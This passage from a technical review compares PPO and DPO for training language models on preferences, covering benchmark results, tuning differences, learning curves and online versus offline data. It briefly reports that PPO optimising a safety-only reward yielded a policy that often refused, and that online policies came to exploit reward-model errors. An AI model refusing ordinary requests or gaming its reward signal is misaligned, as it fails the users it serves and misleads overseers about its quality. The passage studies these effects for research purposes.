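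The dimensions can have the opposite effect when decisions are made over several steps. Nika and colleagues extend their rates to this setting, where they expect a policy to need many more features than a reward. With $d_R=100$ and $d_P=1000$, the two-stage shortfall at 10,000 pairs drops from 0.32 to 0.10, while DPO's stays at 1.0. Writing a response token by token also involves decisions over several steps, so this is a second reason to think that a reward model can need fewer labels because it has less to learn.

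## Direct comparisons of PPO and DPO on benchmarks

The proofs don't settle which method does better with real models, and experimental results conflict. DPO matched or beat PPO in 2023, PPO did better in two broader studies in 2024, and the two performed about equally in a test late that year. Much of the conflict comes from how well each team ran PPO. The language models tested had at most 34 billion parameters and are now several generations old, so the rankings may not hold for current models.

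### The original DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods on film reviews, summaries and dialogue. In the film-review task, GPT-2 Large had to continue the opening words of a review and make it positive. The team used a sentiment classifier as the true reward and to label about 150,000 pairs of continuations, six for each of 25,000 openings. Because they knew the true reward, they could plot it against each policy's KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence.

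DPO also beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own score instead of a learned reward. This is surprising because PPO with the true reward optimises directly for $\pi^*$, the policy with the highest expected reward at its KL divergence. PPO must have fallen short of $\pi^*$, even though the team had normalised its rewards and tuned it. The result is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimise here, but weak evidence about which method learns more from each preference label.

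In a test on summarising forum posts, PPO and DPO started from the same fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model. GPT-4 judged their summaries against ones written by people. DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (which controls how random the generated text is). DPO's $\beta$ was hardly tuned, so DPO might have done better.

People who compared the two methods' summaries side by side preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. The standard error is about 3 points if the judgements were independent. On the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its instructions asked for a concise summary and 47% of the time when they didn't, so the wording of the instructions reversed the ranking.

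The team then tested both policies on summarising news articles, which neither had trained on. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, while PPO's did so 26% of the time. DPO did better on this test even though PPO had used extra unlabelled forum posts during training.

The dialogue experiment had no working PPO baseline. The team tried a publicly available PPO model but could not get better answers from it than from the base Pythia-2.8B. As a stand-in for PPO, they generated 128 answers to each question and kept the one that a learned reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat this stand-in, which is impressive for a method that generates only one answer, but the result does not show how DPO compares with PPO.

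Developers soon adopted DPO. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the report on the Tülu 2 models, describes DPO training as stable even at 70 billion parameters and simpler to implement than PPO.

### A better-tuned PPO

By early 2024, DPO models often led academic benchmarks, while well-known products such as ChatGPT had used PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) set out to explain this difference in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They tested both methods on dialogue, safety and programming, and also tested iterated DPO, a form of online DPO that works in rounds. In each round, a reward model or automatic test labels new responses, and the latest policy becomes the reference.

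#### Dialogue

For dialogue, all methods trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic-HH, which has about 170,000 comparisons. A reward model not used in training scored the answers. The supervised model got 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterated DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718.

Iterated DPO keeps the DPO loss but, like PPO, trains on fresh responses scored by a learned reward model. It closes 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO in this test, so most of PPO's lead seems to come from training on newly scored responses, and less from how PPO weights its updates.

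PPO also beat DPO when GPT-4 judged their answers to 100 questions, with 42 wins, 30 losses and 28 ties. The sample was small enough that, if the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large among the 72 untied comparisons would occur about one time in five. Human raters preferred PPO's answer 45% of the time and DPO's 29% of the time.

The team tuned the two methods unequally. They trained PPO for five epochs and then picked the best checkpoint on validation data, but trained DPO for two. For DPO, they searched over batch sizes and tried a few values of $\beta$. PPO was also more sensitive to $\beta$. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.629, removing more than four-fifths of its lead over the best DPO run.

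The choice of preference pairs affected both PPO and DPO. When Xu, Fu and colleagues used only a subset of the data about helpfulness, PPO scored 0.602 and DPO 0.544. PPO kept 38% of the improvement over the supervised model that it had achieved with the full dataset, and DPO kept about 14%. The subset is both smaller and narrower than the full dataset, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from having less data and how much from narrower coverage.

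#### Safety

The safety experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The team preferred the more helpful response when both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. Models released with the dataset then judged the policies. The table gives the share of safe answers and a helpfulness score relative to Beaver, an existing model:

| Starting model | Method | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
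| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned on general instructions | DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Fine-tuned on general instructions | PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| Also fine-tuned on safe responses | DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also fine-tuned on safe responses | PPO | 99.6% | +4.47 |

The second starting model had already been trained on responses from the preference dataset. Bringing the model closer to the data raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points but hardly changed PPO's. PPO's lead is much larger than in the dialogue test, which fits the idea that DPO's performance drops most when the dataset's responses differ from what the policy would write.

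The paper's main safety table shows a smaller gap, with DPO at 95.8%, but its DPO figures match a run on filtered data and its PPO figures match a run on unfiltered data. The filtering removed every pair in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. When PPO also trained on the filtered pairs, DPO came out ahead:

| Training pairs | DPO, safe answers | DPO, helpfulness | PPO, safe answers | PPO, helpfulness |
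| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| Without pairs where both are unsafe | 80.8% | +2.46 | 92.6% | +5.88 |
| Only one safe and one unsafe response | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |

The reward model was trained only on safe-versus-unsafe pairs, so it learned only about safety. Refusing to answer is always safe, so PPO produced a policy that often refused. PPO did worse than DPO on the same pairs because it thoroughly optimised a poor reward. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the PPO runs appear to start from the first model in the earlier table and the DPO runs from the second.

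#### Why DPO might favour unseen responses

Xu, Fu and colleagues attribute DPO's problems to responses missing from the dataset. They prove that any policy PPO can reach by exactly optimising a reward fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

In their example, the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third a probability of zero. The only preference pair ranks the first response above the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability, even if the policy gives the third a probability of 0.9. The KL penalty rules out this policy for PPO.

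Gradient descent would not find that policy if each response had its own adjustable score, because training on the pair would not change the third response's score. When responses share parameters, however, training on the pair can also raise the probability of an unseen response. In the team's experiment on a small neural network with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. PPO can apply this penalty to unseen responses because it samples from the current policy.

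#### Programming, and what normalisation changed

The programming benchmarks used automatic tests instead of human preferences or a learned reward. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. For iterated DPO, the team sampled five programs per problem and labelled them using the same tests. If all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response.

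They also added three changes to PPO one after another, which makes their study the most direct published test of PPO's signal in a comparison with DPO. The APPS columns show the share of problems that CodeLlama-34B solved with at least one of five programs. The last column shows the dialogue score for Llama 2 7B.

| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
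| Supervised model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Iterated DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 0.678 |
| PPO, batch of 64, no advantage normalisation | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| And a larger batch | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| And a moving-average reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

On programming tasks, PPO beats iterated DPO at every level of difficulty when it uses advantage normalisation, but loses at every level without it.

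In dialogue, advantage normalisation added only 0.010, and PPO was ahead of DPO without it, so rescaling the signal can't explain PPO's lead there. One plausible reason normalisation helped more in programming is that rewards there are all or nothing, so the spread of raw advantages can change sharply from one batch to the next. However, normalisation both centres and rescales the advantages, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

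The paper credits the larger batch with the biggest benefit, but on APPS normalisation added more at every difficulty level. The order in which the changes were added could affect this comparison, because the team never tried a large batch without normalisation. A larger batch should help most on hard problems. If 1% of the policy's responses to them succeed, more than half of all batches of 64 responses contain no success, compared with fewer than 1% of batches of 512. In a batch with no successes, normalisation mostly amplifies the value network's errors.

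The third change lets the reference model slowly follow the policy. This keeps the policy's log-probability margin between two responses close to the reference model's, so the KL penalty cancels less of the reward difference and the raw gradient towards the higher-reward response shrinks more slowly. It also lets the policy drift further from its starting point, so this version of PPO no longer optimises the same objective as DPO.

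PPO's advantage over the supervised model depended on model size. With 7 billion parameters, PPO solved 29.4% of introductory problems, slightly fewer than the supervised model's 30.0%, while iterated DPO solved 20.9%. With 13 billion parameters, PPO solved 36.4% and the supervised model 33.7%.

DPO did much worse than PPO on CodeContest, a harder set of competition problems. The supervised 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the test problems when it could write 1,000 programs for each and submit ten. PPO raised this to 22.4%. Iterated DPO lowered it to 3.2%, and ordinary DPO lowered it to zero, with much of its output meaningless. A fall to zero means that training broke the model, so the result shows that DPO can fail with these settings more than it measures what DPO can learn.

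PPO and DPO learned from different labels in these programming experiments. PPO trained for 16 epochs on newly generated programs, each with its own test result, while DPO trained for one epoch because its performance was already getting worse.

### The same labels across five datasets

Ivison and colleagues gave both methods the same labels and prompts. They trained Tülu 2 13B with each method on five preference datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. For PPO, a 13-billion-parameter reward model learned from the same pairs, and the policy then wrote one new response to each prompt. The team tuned both methods in pilot runs on two of the datasets. They scored the policies on 11 benchmarks in six categories:

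| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | PPO lead in coding | In safety | In reasoning | In truthfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | +0.6 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −1.0 | −2.7 |
| Anthropic-HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −0.6 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −0.7 | +5.4 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +1.1 | +2.2 |

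PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. In the two categories missing from the table, factuality and instruction following, the average difference was close to zero. The overall lead is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the test compares only five pairs of averages.

PPO's average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, a set of votes by visitors to a public website. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly safer on average. Coding is the only category where PPO led on all five datasets, and more than half of that lead came from DPO making the model worse at coding than it was before preference training. In reasoning, the team suggests that PPO gained because its policies more often worked through problems step by step without examples of how to do so.

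The choice of dataset affected scores far more than the choice between PPO and DPO. Moving from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback raised the average by 6.3 points with either method. DPO on UltraFeedback scored 61.0, higher than PPO on any of the other four datasets.

In these PPO runs, the team normalised the advantages but not the rewards, and found PPO robust to large differences in the reward model's range, as one would expect if normalisation divides the scale out. They took only one gradient step on each batch because taking more made training unstable. Clipping has no effect on the first step, so it can't be the reason PPO did better than DPO here.

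#### Reward models, prompts and run-to-run variation

Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's average on UltraFeedback slightly, from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from 53% to 58%. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on more varied data raised its score on a reward-model benchmark from 61.0 to 79.8, but the resulting policy's average fell from 62.2 to 61.6. The benchmark score was therefore a poor guide to how well PPO would do with that reward model.

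Changing PPO's unlabelled prompts can make it perform worse than DPO. With Llama 3 8B, the supervised model averaged 61.3, DPO 64.1 and PPO 65.8 with the large reward model. (The paper's text ranks DPO above PPO for this model, but its table shows PPO ahead.) Replacing some of PPO's prompts with extra maths and coding questions lowered its average to 58.9 and its reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. The reward model had not been trained on questions like these, so inaccurate scoring is one likely cause. However, when the prompts came from GSM8K's own training set, PPO with the large reward model raised Tülu 2's accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 62%.

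In another test, PPO's lead of about one point over DPO nearly disappeared when the team repeated the UltraFeedback run while generating 512 responses at a time instead of 64. They still updated on 64 at a time, so the later updates used slightly outdated responses. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, compared with DPO's 61.0. Larger batches improved results in the programming tests, but there each update also used more responses.

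The 60-hour run had the same set-up as the run that scored 62.2 in the main comparison. If nothing else changed, two runs of the same method differed by 0.5 points, which is not much less than PPO's average lead over DPO.

### Developers' comparisons and choices

The developers of Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1, ran both methods before choosing one. *Tulu 3* (2024) gives the results of an early test on UltraFeedback, which started from a supervised model with an average of 55.7:

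| Method | Settings tried | Average scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Neither PPO nor ordinary DPO improved on the supervised model. Length-normalised DPO improved on it with only two of its six settings, and averaged 54.1 across all six. The best of six attempts has an advantage over the best of two, so the test is stronger evidence that tuning matters than that one loss is better.

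Length-normalised DPO divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, which prevents the DPO weight from collapsing on long responses. If, as before, every chosen token becomes about 5% more likely and every rejected token about 5% less likely, the weight stays at 76% of its initial value whatever the length, using the $\beta$ of 5 that the developers settled on. Ordinary DPO with $\beta=0.1$ would keep only 3.6% of its initial weight on 400-token answers. This difference may not explain the better score, because length normalisation also counters the bias of many judges towards long answers.

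The developers later ran a more careful comparison, in which they trained a reward model on one of their DPO datasets and gave PPO the same prompts. They tried several KL penalties and two learning-rate schedules for PPO, but trained the reward model only once and didn't tune it. PPO's average was slightly lower than DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as many machine-hours.

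The developers thought that more tuning or compute might well improve PPO's scores. They still chose length-normalised DPO for learning from preferences, because it needed less compute and reward models are hard to evaluate. They used PPO in a later stage, where a program checks the answer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this stage raised GSM8K accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6% and the overall average from 64.4 to 64.8. Adding a learned reward model's scores to the automatic checks made GSM8K results worse and overall results noisier.

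A poor result for PPO can still be due to the particular run. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 gradient experiments, PPO barely improved on the supervised models and fell well behind DPO. PPO beat DPO in the 2024 studies, and the gap between them in the Tülu 3 test was much smaller.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO the most widely adopted approach to learning from preferences, citing its simplicity and the cost of generating responses for PPO. These reasons concern convenience rather than quality. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) recommends PPO when the preference data cover too few kinds of response and the developer can afford four to eight times the training cost. It also cites Ivison and colleagues for the claim that DPO can match PPO when the data are good. If anything, their results suggest the opposite, since PPO led by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, the best of the five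 datasets, and its lead was no larger on any other.

### What a higher score implies about sample efficiency

A benchmark comparison usually measures performance at a fixed amount of data, so it gives one point on each method's learning curve. If PPO scores higher with 60,908 labels, the number of extra labels DPO would need to match it depends on how steeply DPO's curve rises from there.

Suppose PPO leads by 1.2 points. If doubling the labels would add 2 points to DPO's score, DPO needs about 1.5 times as many labels to catch up. If doubling adds only 0.5 points, it needs more than five times as many. If DPO's score has stopped rising with more labels, DPO can't catch up by adding them, and the methods differ in the highest score they can reach. DPO could also score higher than PPO when both have fewer labels.

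The UltraFeedback results allow a rough estimate of how much more data DPO would need to match PPO. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO on three subsets of 10,000 pairs and got averages between 57.3 and 58.1, compared with 61.0 on the full set, a gain of about 1.3 points per doubling of the data. If the trend continued, DPO would need about 1.9 times as many labels to make up PPO's lead of 1.2 points, or about 1.5 times as many using the lower PPO score from the repeated run. These estimates are uncertain because each subset contained responses from only one group of models and gains from extra data usually shrink as a dataset grows. The labels also came from GPT-4, so their number doesn't directly measure human effort.

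PPO also required generating and scoring about 61,000 new responses. Training took about three days for the policy and ten hours for the reward model, compared with nine hours for DPO. A developer with plenty of compute and few labels might reasonably use PPO to gain one or two points. With a fixed compute budget, the same developer could use DPO and put the resources saved into better preference data, which made a much larger difference in these experiments.

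## Experiments that vary the amount and source of data

A learning curve shows the score at several dataset sizes, so it is better evidence about sample efficiency than a single benchmark result. A blog post, *Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)*, gives such a curve for PPO and DPO trained on the same preference pairs. Other experiments keep the labels fixed and change where the responses come from, which helps separate the effect of DPO's loss from that of training on stored responses.

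### A learning curve on LeetCode problems

The blog post uses programming problems from LeetCode, a website that automatically tests submitted programs. The team collected 1,200 problems for training and 474 newer ones for testing. GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and other models wrote the programs, and LeetCode's tests decided which were correct. This gave 30,000 training pairs. Both methods started from the same supervised model, which scored 21.2%, and trained on random subsets of the data:

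| Share of the data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 21.4% | 22.6% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 22.8% | 23.2% | 0.4 |
| 60% | 22.6% | 24.2% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 21.5% | 25.1% | 3.6 |
| 100% | 19.8% | 25.8% | 6.0 |

At face value, PPO with 20% of the data did about as well as DPO with 40% or 60%, and DPO did not reach PPO's later scores with any amount of data.

With 474 test problems and one attempt at each, a score near 21% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.7 points if their errors are independent. Only the last gap in the table is more than twice this standard error. DPO's final score is half a standard error below the starting model's, so the post is weak evidence that extra data made DPO worse.

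The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because every policy was tested on the same problems, so luck in which problems were chosen partly cancels out. PPO's steady rise is more convincing than any single gap. If its true score were the same at all five sizes, noise would put the five scores in increasing order only about 1 time in 120.

The assumption of one attempt per problem may also be wrong. Solving 100 of 474 problems gives 21.1% and solving 101 gives 21.3%, so a score of 21.2% is impossible with one attempt each. The scores may be averages over several attempts, but the post doesn't define them.

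The dataset is less varied than its size suggests, because its 30,000 pairs come from only 1,200 problems, an average of 25 pairs each. Pairing each of five correct programs with each of five incorrect ones would produce 25 pairs from just ten programs. If the team chose the pairs in each subset at random, the 20% subset would still include nearly every problem and about two-thirds of the programs. Going from 20% to 100% would then multiply the number of pairs by five but the number of labelled programs by only 1.5.

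The post leaves out the name and size of the starting model, the value of $\beta$, the learning rates, the number of passes over the data and the number of runs. If DPO made one pass over the data in each run, the largest run took five times as many updates as the smallest, so its lower score could be due to longer training.

The post's most important omission is what scored the programs that PPO generated. If a reward model trained on each subset scored them, both methods used the same labels. If LeetCode's tests scored them, PPO received many more labels than the table implies, and the comparison is weak evidence about efficiency per label. The post also lists no authors and has placeholders where its citation should be, so it may be an unpublished draft.

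### The claim that DPO is a form of REINFORCE

The post explains its results by calling DPO a variant of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of a sampled response's log-probability by the response's total reward, without a value network to reduce the noise. The post concludes that DPO needs more data than PPO because DPO also lacks a value network.

This argument doesn't work for offline DPO, which never samples from the policy. A developer could compute the exact gradient of the DPO loss by using every stored pair. They couldn't do this for REINFORCE, because its exact gradient is an average over everything the policy might write. The weight that multiplies each pair's gradient in DPO also falls as the policy makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, while the reward that multiplies the gradient in plain REINFORCE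 doesn't depend on the policy's log-probabilities.

There is a closer connection when the pairs come from the current policy. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the average DPO update to a response depends on the gap between two probabilities. One is the true probability that the response wins a comparison, and the other is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give. For a single pair with reward gap $\Delta r$ and margin $m$, averaging the DPO update over possible labels gives a push of

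$$\beta\,\big[\sigma(\Delta r)-\sigma(\beta m)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{\beta}{4}\,(\Delta r-\beta m),$$

where the approximation holds if $\Delta r$ and $\beta m$ are both small. The right side is the pull from the KL-penalised policy gradient, multiplied by $\beta/4$. Online DPO is therefore approximately REINFORCE with a KL penalty, using the second response as a baseline.

For the two forum-post summaries, with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the bracket on the left is 0.23 at a margin of 0, and the approximation gives 0.25. At a margin of 6, the values are 0.085 and 0.10. The approximation fails for large reward gaps, because DPO's gradient levels off as the gap grows while the policy gradient keeps increasing. With a gap of 5 and a margin of 0, the bracket is 0.49 and the approximation gives 1.25.

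Even where the comparison holds, it doesn't show that DPO is inefficient. The simplified PPO in *Back to Basics*, which is close to REINFORCE with a baseline, did no worse than ordinary PPO.

The post also claims that DPO needs a number of samples on the order of $m^n$, where $m$ here is the vocabulary size and $n$ the maximum response length. Language models share parameters between responses, so learning about one response helps with others. The claim would be true if it never helped. The post's argument would also apply to PPO's reward model, which learns from the same pairs and gives each response a single score. The value network can spread that score over the tokens, but it adds no information about what people prefer.

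### Stored and fresh responses with the same loss

DPO's use of stored responses might explain PPO's lead if its lack of a value network doesn't. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this by using the same loss for online and offline training. They used IPO, the variant of DPO with a squared loss, to avoid differences such as PPO's value network and clipping.

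An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled four public datasets in place of human labellers. Offline training used these labels directly. For online training, a 770-million-parameter preference model learned from the same labels and then labelled new pairs from the current policy, which also had 770 million parameters. Each online run used 32 new pairs per step for 4,000 steps, or 128,000 pairs in total, but no extra labels from the large model.

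Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The gap was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for the offline runs but only one set of values for the online runs, so poor tuning of the offline runs probably doesn't explain the gap. Online training can therefore produce a lead like PPO's without using PPO's loss.

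#### The order of the data

To find out what the online runs gained, the team saved every pair generated and judged during an online run. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. Training on them in random order gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result.

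The responses and labels were identical in the two cases, so the variety of the online data can't explain its advantage. The advantage came from training on each pair while the policy was still similar to the one that generated it. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the match didn't have to be exact.

High-quality responses were not enough either. Offline training improved only slightly on the starting model when both responses in each pair came from the final online policy. It worked better when at least one response came from the starting model.

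This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' advice to include more high-quality responses in DPO data. But their reasoning also requires that the reference model could write those responses. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, so does the ideal policy, and a response the reference model would almost never write is not much better. Good responses are probably most useful when the policy could plausibly write them.

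Online training adds less when the offline data already cover the responses that the reward model scores highest. Tang and colleagues report that Tajwar and colleagues (2024) found no clear gain from it in this case.

The effect of order also depends on the loss. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a loss that only raises the probability of the better response in each pair. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on most datasets, but shuffled online data did about as well as the same data in its original order. Lowering the probability of a response may therefore be the part that works badly with stale data. This fits the earlier finding that DPO can do unintended damage when it penalises responses the policy would hardly ever generate.

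Larger policies narrowed the gap on two of the three datasets tested, but the gap narrowed slowly with ordinary offline data. The largest policy had 11 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for much larger models.

The choice of pairs can affect both the speed of optimisation and the final result. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) prove that DPO with exact gradients converges linearly when it samples responses uniformly and quadratically with an online sampler they designed. Linear convergence removes a fixed share of the remaining error at each step, so the error might fall from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. With quadratic convergence, it might fall from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.0001. These rates are per optimisation step, so they don't show how many labels either sampler needs.

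### Fresh responses with both losses

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with GRPO when both trained on fresh responses. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An automatic checker scored answers to maths problems, and an existing reward model scored answers to ordinary user requests.

They varied how often DPO refreshed the copy of the model that generated its training responses. Offline DPO used only responses from the starting model, online DPO refreshed the copy after every update, and semi-online DPO refreshed it less often. The table gives accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH500 and scores on two instruction-following benchmarks, each with an older GPT-4 judge and then with GPT-4o:

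| Method | MATH500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

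(The paper's headings appear to swap the two middle instruction-following columns. The order here fits the way the paper reports the errors for each benchmark, and it matches another of its tables.)

GRPO beat offline DPO on all five measures. Online DPO matched or passed GRPO on four of them and closed about three-quarters of offline DPO's gap on the fifth. On the maths benchmark, refreshing the copy only every 100 updates was enough to reach 58.9%.

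The starting model wrote the offline responses, and the same reward model or checker judged every method's responses. Offline DPO therefore fell behind because its data became stale, rather than because of another model's responses or worse labels. In the maths runs, the online and semi-online versions also updated the reference model, which returns the DPO weight to its starting value and could explain part of the gain. Offline DPO fell even further behind in the instruction-following runs, which kept the reference model fixed.

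This version of GRPO lacks the two features that shape PPO's signal. It subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it makes only one update per batch, so clipping has no effect. The result suggests that the difference between raw advantages and DPO's shrinking weight matters little when both methods train on fresh responses. The experiment doesn't test PPO with a value network and normalised advantages.

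Lanchantin and colleagues also saw DPO runs suddenly diverge, and found that this happened less often when they raised the small constant in Adam's denominator. They suspect that when the constant is too small, Adam keeps taking steps of nearly the same size even when the gradient is tiny, so the updates are mostly noise. If so, Adam can cancel the fading of the signal in DPO much as normalisation does in PPO, with a similar risk of amplifying noise.

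#### How much of PPO's lead remains

The most direct estimate for PPO itself comes from the dialogue experiment by Xu, Fu and colleagues, in which PPO kept just over a third of its lead when DPO was iterated. Refreshing the data more often might have narrowed the gap further. In the comparison with GRPO, little or no lead remained.

For dialogue and maths, the source of the responses probably accounts for most of the difference between PPO and offline DPO. The cause is less clear for programming, where PPO kept a large lead over iterated DPO. Iterated DPO performed worse there than the model it started from, so the gap could come from the loss or from badly chosen settings.

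### The role of the explicit preference model

Online training differs from offline DPO not only in using fresh responses but also, usually, in adding a separate model to judge them. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that this model is a key reason for the gap between the two approaches.

The experiments trained Pythia-2.8B on relabelled pairs from Anthropic-HH, with a larger reward model in place of human judgement. Iterative DPO first fitted a preference model to the same pairs that offline DPO used. Then, in each of three rounds, it generated responses to a different third of the prompts, used the preference model to choose the best and worst, and trained on those.

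The team also proposed DP3O, which doesn't generate any responses. It trains a preference model on the stored pairs, then runs DPO on the same pairs using a mixture of the original labels and the preference model's probabilities. For example, if the preference model gives the chosen response a 70% chance of winning and DPO uses only that probability, the pair's gradient reaches zero at a scaled margin of 0.85 instead of increasing the margin indefinitely.

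| Method | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the chosen responses | Training hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, after round 1 | 53.0% | 29.5% | Not given |
| Iterative DPO, after round 2 | 78.0% | 45.7% | Not given |
| Iterative DPO, after round 3 | 84.3% | 61.1% | 2.67 |

DP3O closed about 70% of the gap between offline and iterative DPO when outputs were compared with the starting model's, and about 40% when they were compared with the chosen responses. Two versions of DPO that smooth every label by the same amount did worse than ordinary DPO, so the preference model's probabilities for individual pairs seem to be useful. Using an explicit preference model can therefore extract more from stored pairs than DPO alone.

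The explicit preference model doesn't explain the whole gap between online and offline training, though. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, such a model had labelled the shuffled data, and offline training on those data still did much worse than online training on most datasets. Both the extra model and the fresh responses appear to help.

Zhang and colleagues give two more pieces of evidence that explicit models learn preferences better. The explicit model was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 responses, and its probabilities were closer to the true ones. The second comparison may be unfair to DPO, because the formula they give for the policy's implied probabilities leaves out $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 10 implies a 73% preference, but without $\beta$ it implies more than 99.99%. Leaving out $\beta$ doesn't change how the responses rank, so the first result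 is unaffected.

In another test, the policy memorised randomly flipped labels, but the explicit reward model didn't. This fits the theoretical suggestion that ordinary training tends to find simpler rewards than policies.

### Performance per human label

PPO and iterative DPO can keep reusing one set of human labels through a reward or preference model. Tang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both got better results this way from the same original labels. Their findings are consistent with small-sample tests by Shi, Song and colleagues, in which an explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as labels became scarce. Neither Tang's nor Zhang's experiments varied the number of labels, so we can't work out how many more offline DPO would need to match these results.

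Reusing labels also stops helping eventually, so extra generation can't replace new labels indefinitely. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the smaller preference model became less accurate on the online policy's responses as the policy moved away from the original data. Win rates rose at first, then fell as the policy optimised the model's errors.

Bad labels can reverse the advantage. Zhang and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random and measured win rates against the starting model:

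| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 78.6% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
| 30% | 66.0% | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| 45% | 52.1% | 54.2% | 16.8% |

With 45% of the labels flipped, offline DPO learned almost nothing, but iterative DPO made the model much worse. The iterative model's win rate was 24.4% after the first round and fell in each later one. A preference model with purely random errors would have left the policy near 50%. The preference model had probably learned a wrong but consistent preference, which each round of generation reinforced.

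The gains per label cost compute, and the price varies a lot between experiments:

| Experiment | Offline DPO | Method that generates responses | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ivison and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 9 hours | PPO, about three days plus ten hours for the reward model | +1.2 points on average |
| *Tulu 3* | 4 machine-hours | PPO, about 56 machine-hours | Slightly lower |
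| Zhang and colleagues, clean labels | 0.92 hours | Iterative DPO, 2.67 hours | +5.7 points in win rate |

The score changes are on different scales, so the table doesn't show which experiment gained the most for the compute it used. Generation can take about three to fourteen times as much compute as offline DPO, sometimes without improving the score.

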